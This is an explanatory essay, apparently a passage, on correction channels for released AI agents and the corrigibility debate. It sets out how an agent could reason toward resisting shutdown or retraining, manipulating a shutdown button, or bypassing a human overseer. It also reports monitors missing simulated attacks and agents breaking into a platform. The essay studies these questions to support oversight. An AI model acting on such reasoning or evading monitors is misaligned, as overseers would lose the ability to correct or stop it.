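# Correction Channels for AI Agents After Release: Signed Updates, Expiring Credentials, Compute Licences and Dead-Man Switches

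## Released agents and the ways to reach them

An AI agent is a system that combines a language model with software tools so that it can carry out tasks that a chatbot would only explain how to do. Definitions vary, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) required the thirty products it surveyed to work with little human oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside themselves, and cope with loosely worded instructions.

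A correction channel is any means by which authorised people can stop, limit or change an agent after its release. Examples include signed software updates, credentials that expire unless somebody renews them, chips that need a licence to keep computing, and switches that halt an agent when an expected signal fails to arrive. Without such a channel, the agent's good behaviour depends entirely on what its developer did before release.

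An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a program around the model, which turns some of that text into action. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, gives the example of an email. The model emits a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. The program is conventional software, so closing its account or cutting its connection stops it, whatever the model goes on to produce.

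A furniture maker might give an agent the job of keeping its workshop stocked with screws, glue and packaging. The agent reads the stock database, compares suppliers, and orders through the company's account at an online wholesaler. The model chooses which glue to buy, and the program places the order using the company's credentials, which are the passwords or digital keys that open the account.

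### Four degrees of release

"Release" covers several situations, and they differ in who can still intervene.

At the first degree, the developer hosts the agent on its own servers, customers reach it over the internet, and the developer keeps nearly full control. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, lists the developer's options: bar certain users, cap how often they call the model, remove a capability, forbid a use, or shut the model down. The developer cannot always use these powers selectively. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of them. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored the public model worldwide on 1 July, after training a filter against the bypass that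 the government had cited.

At the second degree, a customer runs the agent's program on servers rented from a cloud company, and the program usually calls a model that another firm serves. This splits control among the three. The model's developer can refuse the program's requests, but tool calls the program has already issued still go through. The cloud company can shut down the server, but the customer can start the program on another one. The customer can do the most to stop the agent, if it wants to. Model developers still have considerable control in today's market, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of their thirty agents relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

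The third degree begins when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy them, alter them and run them on their own machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible because nobody can recall the weights. Nothing on the *Deployment Corrections* list is available any longer. The owner of the machine can still switch the agent off. If the owner won't, only outsiders can intervene, such as the wholesaler, which can close an account, or the bank, which can refuse a payment.

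Agents at the fourth degree have no operator. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes an imagined future law for such agents, but it starts from existing technology. An agent can run on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by thousands of independent computers, and pay its own bills from its own digital wallet. If its owner dies or loses the keys, nothing on the ledger records this and the agent keeps running. The paper's current example is Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold wallets and social-media accounts and issue cryptocurrencies to cover their costs. Some firms could still refuse to deal with an agent. For instance, a company that issues a digital currency can freeze the agent's funds, and a website can delist it.

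For now, the fourth degree consists of small experiments and a plausible trend. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes the agents then on the market as "autonomous only in name", since whoever runs the host computer can override them. In *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), Qu, Zhao and colleagues call agents without operators a near-term possibility, but concede that there is limited evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. They cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance work on which leading agents completed about 2.5 percent of the projects, though that figure is old for this field. They also observe that an agent with its own money still stops when its host shuts down the one server it runs on.

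### What has to be right at the start

A released agent acts on its own and runs where its developer cannot easily change it. An agent running from published weights clearly fits this definition, while a hosted agent barely does.

A developer that can do little to correct an agent after release has to do more beforehand. Front-loading means putting everything the agent will need to behave well into its training and design before release. The one-shot burden is how reliable the agent must be at release because nobody can repair a failure afterwards. A correction channel might reduce this burden. The first example in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay on the same difficulty, is Viking 1, a NASA probe that operated on Mars for six years before its battery began to degrade. No technician could reach it, so any fix had to go through equipment that the engineers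 had built in before the launch in August 1975.

Channels also differ in what they can do once they reach the agent. A stop channel can only halt it, while a repair channel can also change its instructions, permissions or weights. If the furniture maker can only close the wholesaler account, it stops the good orders along with the bad ones. With a repair channel, it could lower the spending limit, add a rule about glue, or swap in a better model. Anthropic used both kinds in June 2026, first a withdrawal and then a new filter, which it could do because the models were on servers it controlled.

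*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that shutdowns and changes to the underlying model both conflict with the stability that customers and researchers want. Neither undoes what an agent has already done. Perez lists effects that remain after a halt, including messages sent, payments made and records changed.

### Keys, tokens, clocks and enclaves

Correcting a distant machine means sending a message to it, or to something it depends on. Anyone can send a message, so the recipient needs a way to check that an order is genuine. Ordinary computer security provides the tools for this.

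A private key is a long secret number. Its owner computes from it a second number, the public key, and can hand that one to everybody, because working back from the public key to the private one would take impossibly long. The pair makes digital signatures possible. The owner feeds a message and the private key into a formula, and the result is the signature:

signature = Sign(private key, message)

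Anyone who has the public key can then run a matching check:

Verify(public key, message, signature) = valid or invalid

If even one character of the message changes, the signature check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that somebody with the private key approved this exact text, but not that the person still works for the company or that the order is recent, so a well-designed order includes a date or serial number inside the signed text.

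Signatures can also record what an agent may buy. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets login standards, describes a Google payment protocol with two signed records. The first holds the user's general instruction, such as to buy screws from approved suppliers up to a weekly spending limit. The second records approval of a specific basket of goods. For pre-authorised tasks, the agent may produce the second record itself if the purchase meets the conditions in the first exactly.

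An access token is a small piece of data that a login service issues after confirming who is requesting it. The program attaches the token to each request. The verifier is the service or device that checks the token before letting the agent act, in this case the wholesaler's server. A token usually specifies what its holder may do and until when. South wants tokens for agents to name both the person who delegated the authority and the agent that uses it, because agents today often act under the user's own identity. This would make correction harder, because if the purchasing agent logs in as the purchasing manager, the wholesaler cannot block the agent without also blocking the manager.

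*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorisation, which determines whether that party may take a particular action. An order can therefore carry a valid token and still not be allowed.

Expiry dates work reliably only if the clocks involved agree. If a token expires at six o'clock and the wholesaler's clock is ten minutes slow, the agent can use it there for ten extra minutes. Computers avoid this by regularly synchronising their clocks with a trusted time source.

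The last tool is the secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, a walled-off region of a processor whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) identifies its defining capability as remote attestation, which lets the hardware prove to a remote party that a specific piece of code is running in a genuine, untampered enclave. An enclave can strengthen the deployer's control or the agent's independence, depending on who sets it up. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a commercial use by Turnkey, a key-management company. The private key stays in the enclave, the agent can only request signatures, and the service checks each request against value caps and a list of permitted recipients before it signs. Hu and Fangting instead describe an agent that generates its own key inside an enclave, where nobody, including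 its deployer, can extract the key or sign in its place.

### Five steps, all of which must work

Suppose an update to the furniture maker's stock database hides deliveries that are still on the road. Every night the agent sees too little glue and orders more. Each order is under the spending limit and looks sensible on its own.

Before anyone can correct an agent, somebody has to notice that it is going wrong. Perez describes this kind of failure as drift, where no single step would justify stopping the agent and the problem shows only in the total. A monitor that adds up a week's orders might catch it. Deliberate misbehaviour is harder to catch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on 40 specially designed simulated attacks. Half of the attacks escaped detection every time, and the monitor reliably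 caught only eight.

Somebody then has to decide whether to stop the agent. The warehouse clerk sees the glue piling up, the purchasing manager is responsible for the account, and an administrator in another building can cancel the token. Until these three talk, the agent keeps buying. OpenAI tightened this step after July 2026, when agents it was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Its staff must now pause suspicious activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

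The administrator then has to get the order to its recipients, which may include the login service, the wholesaler and the cloud company. If the purchasing agent has handed part of its work to helper agents with their own tokens, the withdrawal has to reach them too, a problem South calls largely unsolved.

The order must arrive with proof that it is genuine. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Without such proof, a rival of the furniture maker could stop its agent in the same way. The administrator's signature prevents this if the wholesaler checks it against a public key it already holds and the private key stays secret.

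The last step is enforcement, which has to make the next order for glue fail. South recommends separating the component that decides whether to allow a request from the component that intercepts the request and applies the decision, so that one policy change takes effect everywhere requests are intercepted. Surapani and colleagues add that the check should run every time the agent uses a tool. If the wholesaler checks the token only at login, an agent that logged in this morning can keep ordering all day.

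A correction channel works only if all five steps work. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole channel would work about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Real steps are not independent, since a clear alarm makes for a quick decision, but even a perfect switch cannot make up for a monitor that misses half of what it should detect.

### Where enforcement can sit

The final step can happen in three places.

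One channel is the agent itself, which receives an order to change or shut down and complies. This needs no outside party and works wherever the agent runs. But it depends on corrigibility, the agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting, and a new owner of published weights may have trained that disposition away.

Another way to reach an agent is through the permissions it borrows from others, such as the wholesaler account, the payment service or the rented server. Revoking these does not depend on the agent's consent. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, for one request or for a whole company account. According to Axios, MuleSoft claims that the block holds even when the agent tries to evade it. Blocking permissions affects only what an agent does through other people's systems, so it has little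 effect on a model running on its owner's machine.

The third place to reach an agent is the chip it runs on. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed processors that work only with valid authorisation. A compute licence of this kind is a signed permission that lets a chip do a set amount of work before it needs a new licence.

Perez divides the ground more finely, by the points at which someone can halt a running system.

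| Where the halt falls | What it leaves behind | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions already issued | Model provider |
| The program's access to a tool | The program and its other tools | Customer |
| The program's server | The model, and the option of restarting the program elsewhere | Customer or cloud company |
| The model's servers | The program, with tool calls under way | Model provider |
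| The processors | Effects already produced elsewhere | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Effects already produced elsewhere, and possibly damaged logs | Utility or data centre |

None of the six ways to reach an agent stops everything, and no single party controls all six. Perez surveyed forty governance instruments, and none of those in force covers the servers a deployment runs on, the processors or the power supply.

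### Orders that must arrive, permissions that lapse

Cancelling a token works only if the cancellation gets through. If the network fails that evening, the agent keeps buying glue. The furniture maker could instead issue a token that expires at six every evening unless the company renews it, so that a network failure would stop the purchases. Chemical plant engineers have long relied on this principle. Perez notes that in a common design, the loss of power or signal drives the process to a safe state.

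Compute licences rely on the same reversal, as does the heartbeat, a signed message sent at regular intervals to show that the agent is still authorised. A dead-man switch stops the agent when the heartbeat fails to arrive. An ordinary outage therefore halts working agents along with faulty ones. A time limit is also a poor constraint on an agent that can place hundreds of orders in an hour, so South suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows.

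The company can stop the agent by not renewing its token, without having to send a command and prove it genuine. But someone still has to notice the glue purchases. If the company's computer renews the token automatically every evening, the agent will keep buying, so expiry protects the company only if someone checks the purchases before each renewal.

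## The view that a correction channel leaves the problem one-shot

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned for some two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. He thinks a correction channel does not change the kind of problem a builder faces, and made the case in 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. The title refers to artificial superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than humanity, but the core of the argument applies to any machine that leaves its builder's reach.

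He compares the probe to an aircraft, which keeps its weight throughout the flight and falls if its wings stop working. In the same way, a probe on Mars stays out of reach however many software updates it accepts. The engineers can use the radio link to fix other things, but if the link itself breaks, they have no way to fix it and are back where they would have been without one.

The argument rests only on the assumption that every correction channel depends on parts of the machine that can fail. It doesn't require that most faults, or even many, disable the channel. A second channel helps if it works and no single fault can disable both. The builder still has to get the channel right before release. Adding a channel therefore shifts some of the work that must be right before release to the channel itself, and how much of that work it eliminates has to be calculated.

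Yudkowsky accepts that most mistakes with a released machine will be fixable, but thinks this misses the point. A project is one-shot if some failure would end it, however many other failures it could survive. A shoe company, for example, can make a bad shoe and then a better one, but it usually gets only one chance to survive as a company before its money runs out.

### How JPL lost Viking 1

His leading example is the Viking 1 lander, which touched down on Mars on 20 July 1976 for a mission that NASA expected to last 90 days. It was still sending pictures and weather data six years later. The fullest account of the lander's end is in Mudgway's *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (1983), a report for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA.

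By 1982 the lander's radio link had few backups left. Controllers had switched off the Viking 1 orbiter, which used to relay data, in August 1980. One of the lander's two receivers had also failed. Mudgway's diagram of the radio system connects that receiver to a low-gain antenna, which picks up signals from a wide range of directions. The surviving receiver worked only through the high-gain antenna, a dish that had to point at Earth. A program in the lander's memory aimed the dish, using directions that were good until 1994. Receiving commands and sending data now both depended on that program.

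The team knew the link was fragile. In November 1981 an engineer, A. Britting, proposed a fallback in case the second receiver failed too, and in January 1982 controllers sent it to the lander. If eight scheduled sessions, or roughly two months, passed without a signal from Earth, the lander would start transmitting without being prompted.

The batteries were the more pressing worry. JPL's *Viking Lander 2 Mission Concluded* records that JPL had already lost the other Viking lander in 1980 when its batteries lost power. By January 1982, three of the four batteries on Viking 1 were losing capacity. Draining them deeply and recharging them restored capacity for a while, but in one case 80% of the gain had disappeared four months later. In August, battery experts reviewed the problem, and JPL adopted a new routine that would discharge the batteries to a known voltage instead of for a fixed time.

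On 19 November 1982 a ground station in Australia transmitted the new routine. The lander should have replied during the same session but didn't, and JPL declared an emergency the next day. Engineers first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch, but within a week they found that their battery instructions had overwritten the dish's pointing data. The dish was still moving on schedule, but the lander was now using battery settings to aim it, so it would face Earth only by chance.

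The rescue attempt lasted three months. Engineers used an old simulation of the lander to work out where the dish might be pointing, then transmitted at high power, hoping that a command would reach it from the side. Early in December they discovered another mistake. They had left a required sequence of bits out of three sets of commands, so the lander could not have acted on any of them. In February 1983 they began using new software that sent commands faster, and they transmitted 312 in one session. They also tried driving the dish to the end of its travel, in case the computer's record of its position was wrong. They made their last search on 25 February and found nothing.

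JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) said in April that contact was probably impossible, although engineers would listen once more on 5 May for an automatic transmission. Britting's fallback was a sensible precaution against a dead receiver, but it was little use against a misdirected dish because it transmitted through that same dish.

Accounts differ on the date of the update. Yudkowsky puts it on 11 November, and NASA's mission page gives the same date for the faulty command that cut communications. JPL's own log, which Mudgway reproduces, has 19 November. Lakdawalla (2010), in *Spirit*, reports that JPL last heard from the lander on 12 November, at the weekly session before the faulty command, so the earlier date is probably that of the last contact, give or take a day. Yudkowsky also writes that the antenna lost the orbiter, which had been off for two years,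 but neither slip affects his argument.

### Three claims, and the one that Viking supports

Yudkowsky's essay makes three independent claims: that some failures after release cannot be repaired, that builders learn too little from trials before release to prevent those failures, and that having a correction channel makes builders overconfident.

Viking is direct evidence that some failures cannot be repaired. If anything, it is a worse case than the aircraft comparison suggests, because the correction channel itself caused the loss. Until 19 November the lander still had a working link, although its batteries were failing. A signature check would have accepted the commands that ended the mission because they were genuine, just as it accepts faulty updates to commercial software. The Soviet probe Phobos 1 was lost in a similar way. According to *Phobos 1 lost*, an entry on a space-history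 site, a typing error in one line of code turned a routine command into an order to shut down the system that kept the probe steady, so it could no longer point its antenna at Earth.

Still, the same channel had kept Viking going. The battery treatment of early 1982 depended on it, and it survived many ordinary failures. Of the 72 sessions in Mudgway's tally for August 1980 to October 1982, seven failed to return good telemetry, but the lander kept working. On 28 October 1981 somebody sent the wrong command. That session was lost, but the next one, a week later, went normally. Thirteen months later, another bad transmission ended the mission because the error affected a different part of the system. Other missions have fared better. NASA's *Significant Incidents In Uncrewed Missions* records that when the star tracker on the Deep Space 1 probe failed in 1999, engineers sent up a software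 patch that let the probe navigate with its science camera.

Viking is poor evidence that earlier trials teach too little. Engineers had six years of experience with this very lander, and Mars did nothing unexpected. They were wrong about which part of the memory was already in use. Yudkowsky supports the claim about trials with a different probe, the Mars Observer, which cost $813 million and went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine was restarted. No test on Earth could have reproduced that long a period of weightlessness. This is a good example of a test missing the condition that mattered, in a field where scientists know the underlying physics very well, but we can't tell from one example how often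 that happens.

The Viking record hardly bears on Yudkowsky's point about overconfidence. He makes that point with an invented manager who brags that his probe won't be inaccessible because it has an antenna for updates. Yudkowsky doubts that such a person would have even a 10% chance of landing a probe. The people in Mudgway's report don't resemble this manager. They expected the second receiver to fail, prepared for it, and called in specialists about the batteries.

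Mudgway does describe an operation that had worn down. The mission had run for about 25 times its planned length. The computers that once sent commands automatically had been retired, along with most of the staff, and people now loaded command sequences by hand. He doesn't blame the overwrite on any of this. But a developer who promises to correct an agent for years takes on the same upkeep, and the channel can decay even if nobody is complacent.

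### How much earlier failures can teach

The dispute over trials predates the essay. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal. One was that people must align a dangerously capable AI on the "first critical try". Aligning an AI means making it pursue what its developers intend, and a try is critical if failure would probably prevent any further attempt.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people have to succeed on the first critical try with the claim that "you can't learn anything about alignment from experimentation and failures before the critical try". Christiano rejects the second claim and expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments, much as they do in ordinary research and development. Readers of the 2026 essay revived the quoted phrase.

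The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a related point in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, writing that "you do still get to learn from non-existential failures". Researchers might, for example, catch an AI trying to seize power, stop it, and study what happened. Both men are arguing about what comes before the critical try, and neither denies that there is one or that failing it would be final.

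Yudkowsky replies that he accepts people can learn something, but questions whether they can learn enough. NASA had learned a great deal from earlier probes, which is why the Mars Observer nearly worked, but it still failed. He also expects lessons about AI to transfer badly, because researchers can only experiment safely on systems too weak to defeat them. An AI that could defeat them is in a different situation and may behave differently.

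This difficulty is real, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher whom Yudkowsky's defenders had accused of misreading him, restated his own position under the essay. He accepts that each new level of capability brings some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe, but he thinks work with weaker systems can substantially change that chance and that the essay gives no reason to believe otherwise. He seems right about the essay. Yudkowsky's examples establish that preparation can fall short, which Christiano and Carlsmith never denied. Settling the question would require a good estimate of how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, which neither side has.

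In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offered the most useful clarification by defining "first" and "critical" separately. How far a try counts as "first" depends on how much it differs from everything before it, so the first rocket into orbit is very much a first try, and the eleventh flight of an identical capsule is barely one. A try is "critical" if failure would already be unacceptable. Realistic testing makes a try less of a first, while redundancy, monitoring and correction channels make it less critical.

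Kokotajlo is no optimist. He expects several critical tries as each generation of AI helps to build the next, and even good odds wear down quickly when they have to hold repeatedly. With a one-in-three chance of failure each time, two independent tries give

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%

as the chance that at least one of them fails. But he does concede that people can convert some critical tries into ordinary ones, and doing that is the whole purpose of a correction channel.

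His distinction also shows how far the argument applies to the agents on sale today. The furniture maker's purchasing agent, running from published weights on somebody else's machine, might well be irretrievable. It isn't critical, because the company will survive a storeroom full of glue. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the Mars Observer, which was one-shot for the people who had staked their careers on it but not for humanity. A developer who loses a modest agent can learn from the failure and release a better one. The argument is stronger the more damage a single agent could do before anyone stops it.

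### Whether somebody could have caught the fault

Another reply is that the historical failures were preventable. A commenter on the essay observed that a better understanding of one component would probably have saved each project: the update process on Viking and the valve on the Mars Observer.

Viking's fault did not exist until 1982, so no check before launch could have found it. However, JPL had a working simulation of the lander, which engineers used after the loss to calculate where the misplaced battery settings would send the dish. If they had run the new instructions through it on 18 November, before transmitting them, they might well have seen the dish turn away.

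The commenter concedes that nobody knew beforehand which component needed the extra work, but suspects that if engineers had fixed that one, Yudkowsky would have used another failed mission as his example. A collection of failed missions doesn't show how often missions fail, though it does suggest that careful people keep overlooking something.

The objection is stronger for correction channels than for whole missions, because anyone who builds a channel knows that it matters, whereas NASA could not know in advance that a particular valve would. The builders can keep the channel's essential data where an update cannot overwrite it. Software developers can also try an update on an exact copy of the agent first, which JPL could not do. This would catch an accident like Viking's, but it is much weaker protection against an agent that can tell when it is being tested. Kokotajlo points out that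 rockets and cars never try to do this.

### Drift against correction

Another reader proposed dropping the word "oneshotness" altogether and treating the problem as one in control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping systems on course. On this reading a system drifts away from what its operators want at some rate, and the operators push it back at some rate:

daily change in error = drift − correction

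Suppose the purchasing agent orders 40 litres of glue too many every night, and the furniture maker can return up to 100 litres a day. Someone who checks once a week will find 280 surplus litres. Returns outpace the new orders by 60 litres a day, so the surplus is gone in under five days. If the wholesaler accepts only 30 litres a day, the surplus keeps growing even if the company returns as much as it can. If the storeroom has room for 500 surplus litres, the company has twelve days to notice the error before the storeroom overflows and returns can no longer undo the damage.

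The commenter applies this to all of Yudkowsky's cases. On Viking, the rate of correction fell to zero when the dish turned away. On the Mars Observer, it was zero throughout because no sensor detected the leaking vapour. Yudkowsky's third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French planners expected a German army to need at least three days, and more likely a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to bring up troops. They overestimated their own speed and underestimated the Germans'. Advanced AI might be hard to correct in time because it could act faster than people respond, hide its drift, and interfere with attempts to correct it.

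This version still includes a point of no return, but the argument is now about things people can try to estimate: how fast an agent could go wrong, how soon anyone would notice, and how quickly they could act. That is much better than arguing over what counts as one shot.

But comparing rates would not have warned the Viking team. The batteries were fading over months and JPL could send commands about once a week, so by that measure the engineers were comfortably ahead on 18 November. Then a single correction left them unable to make any more. The rate at which operators can make corrections depends on the state of the machine, which both drift and the corrections themselves can change. The control-theory reading therefore leads back to Yudkowsky's point about the wings.

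An agent's developer is better placed than JPL was in one respect. Losing contact with a space probe is itself the failure, but a dead-man switch would stop an agent whose channel broke instead of leaving it unsupervised. The switch itself would still have to work from the first day.

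## The view that the agent must be willing to be corrected

An AI agent might resist a correction if it can foresee it and has a reason to avoid it, whereas nothing aboard Viking 1 worked against the engineers trying to reach it. Some researchers conclude that no correction channel will last against a capable agent that opposes it, and that developers should therefore train agents to accept correction before anything else.

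The standard definition of this disposition, known as corrigibility, comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2015). A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown, and preferably helps with them. It doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. If a safety measure breaks, the agent repairs it or at least reports the fault. Any agents it builds also accept correction.

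Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent has the single goal of keeping the shelves full, and can reason about its own situation. If the company switches it off, the shelves will probably be emptier, so the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no fear of death. It has a similar reason to avoid being given a new goal. If the company wants to reprogram it to keep stock low and save cash, the agent will judge that plan by how full it leaves the shelves. Learning that the company had wanted low stock all along wouldn't change this, because the agent acts on the goal it has. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

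Strong locks might stop an agent from resisting correction, but Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". Nobody, they say, would fix a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil. Penalties for deception have the same defect, since the agent still has a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. On this view, expiring tokens and signed updates are useful against mistakes but a poor defence against an agent searching for gaps in them.

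However, an agent won't necessarily resist shutdown just because shutdown would hinder one of its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes. What it does then depends on how much weight it gives each goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to a well-known mathematical argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown: what an agent would do under most reshufflings of its goals is weak evidence of what it will do with the goals it has.

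Thorstad also rejects a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that every set of rewards that fits the training data is equally likely. On that assumption, a model that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be at least as likely to steal an albino snake as to leave it alone. Real models generalise such lessons much better than that, though imperfectly. The 2015 argument is therefore strongest for a single-minded agent, and how single-minded an agent is depends on its training. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, but those results don't show that models usually resist.

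### Paying an agent to stop

Soares and colleagues tried to write down a goal that would make an agent accept a shutdown button. The obvious approach is to score the agent on its work until somebody presses the button, and on shutting down after that.

Suppose the purchasing agent expects to earn 8 points by carrying on. It has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button if shutdown earns it only 3 points, and a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by misbehaving, if shutdown earns it 12. If shutdown earns it exactly 8, it has no reason to do either. But if a supplier then goes bankrupt and the agent expects only 5 points from its work, it again has a reason to get itself shut down.

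Stuart Armstrong, another of the paper's authors, had proposed adjusting the payment automatically. If U_N is the score for normal work and U_S the score for shutting down, the agent receives U_N when nobody presses the button and U_S + f when somebody does, where

f = E(U_N, if nobody presses) − E(U_S, if somebody presses)

and E means the expected value. The term f compensates the agent for the work it loses and takes away whatever it expected to gain from shutdown. The agent does shut down on command, and it won't pay even a small cost merely to change the chance of a press.

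The agent also plans as though nobody will ever press the button. If it writes software for warehouse machinery, it will make no effort to ensure that the machinery obeys a stop command. It may also use the button to avoid bad news. In the paper's example, a coin toss brings the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays untouched only on heads. The formula then values the gamble at 10, so the agent builds the arm.

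The paper ended without a solution. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which presents the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position, reports that workshops with mathematicians didn't produce one either. It also says, though, that the world has put little effort into the problem.

### An agent that isn't sure

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled a robot that tries to serve a human but is deliberately left uncertain about exactly how much she values each outcome. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her either allow it or switch the robot off.

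Say the purchasing agent is considering a bulk order of a new glue. The order is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The purchasing manager knows which, because she knows the factory's plans. The agent's options are worth:

acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switching off: 0

deferring to a manager who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent does best by deferring to the manager, because the manager blocks the bad order and lets the good one through. The agent leaves the off switch alone because the switch helps it achieve its goal.

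Now suppose the manager makes the wrong call with probability e, whichever kind of order it is. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

At e = 0.4 this equals 2, the same as acting without asking. In general, if the agent thinks the order is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, deferring is worth 10 × (1 − p − e) more than acting. Deferring is therefore better only when e is less than 1 − p, which means the manager must be wrong less often than the agent expects to be.

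An agent that is 99% sure that its action is right will defer only to a manager who errs less than once in a hundred decisions. If the agent is completely sure, it gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect manager, since she would only approve what it was going to do anyway, and it loses whenever she errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general, and sometimes the agent is right not to defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

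But the agent acts on how sure it is, so an overconfident agent bypasses the manager just as a well-informed one would. A developer can't solve this simply by making the agent more uncertain. In the paper's simulations, agents that were more uncertain than the evidence warranted did less useful work, and the loss grew with the number of actions available to them.

The game also treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information. According to the paper itself, a robot with other sources might disable the switch, get the information elsewhere, and only then decide. Soares and colleagues had already objected that an agent may be uncertain about the wrong thing. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The human must also be willing to use the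 switch. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, notes that people may keep a system running because they enjoy its benefits, even when they should stop it.

### Thornley's theorem and the obedient dog

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked in 2024 which general features of an agent make the shutdown problem hard. He defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

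As Thorstad sets it out, Thornley's first theorem rests on six assumptions. Most are ordinary conditions of consistent choice. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and it plans by working backwards from its later choices. The last assumption is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. An agent that meets all six and prefers the future in which it stays on will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. If it prefers the future in which it is off, it will press the button itself. Perez points out that patience and a fine sense of which outcomes are better make an agent useful but can also strengthen its incentive to interfere.

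Thorstad replies that the theorem describes what the agent prefers before anyone has spoken to it, and compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat something foul it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on might do serious harm, so the agent may change its mind about which future is better. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also object to ignoring a request, which contradicts the assumption that tampering doesn't matter in itself.

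The first reply has the same weakness as the off-switch game, since an agent that is sure of its own judgment will discount the warning. The second assumes that training has already taught the agent to respect requests, which is what Soares and colleagues want developers to secure first. So neither the theorem nor the dog example shows whether trained models will resist shutdown. The disagreement is about how hard it is to teach that respect, and Thorstad limits his case to requests made when catastrophe looms.

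Thornley's own remedy is to give the agent preferences only between futures of the same length, so that it has no reason to prolong its run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents this way in 2026, in grid worlds where they collect coins, and the agents learned the intended behaviour almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that such an agent may miss out on rewards. In his example, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can extend it by three and collect more coins. An ordinary agent extends it, while one trained to be neutral about length chooses at random, however many coins the longer game offers. A purchasing agent trained this way would not resist letting its token lapse, but it also wouldn't do much to stay in service when the company needed it.

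Conitzer explores the opposite incentive, an agent whose main goal is to be shut down and which does useful work only when it can't achieve that. Its developer keeps it in a deliberately weak enclosure with an off switch outside. An agent of modest ability can't reach the switch and does its job, while a dangerously capable one breaks out and shuts itself down. The agent might do damage on the way, for instance by first building other systems to keep it off. If it shuts down too often, developers might also strengthen the enclosure until the safeguard is useless. The idea suits released agents poorly because whoever runs the agent would have to maintain the enclosure.

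### Nayebi's ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) contains the most ambitious proof so far. Nayebi first shows that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements for a shutdown button in every environment that contains an off switch, a way for the agent to rewrite its own reward, and disasters that the reward counts as successes. He therefore splits the reward into five objectives, in strict order of priority: wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task well.

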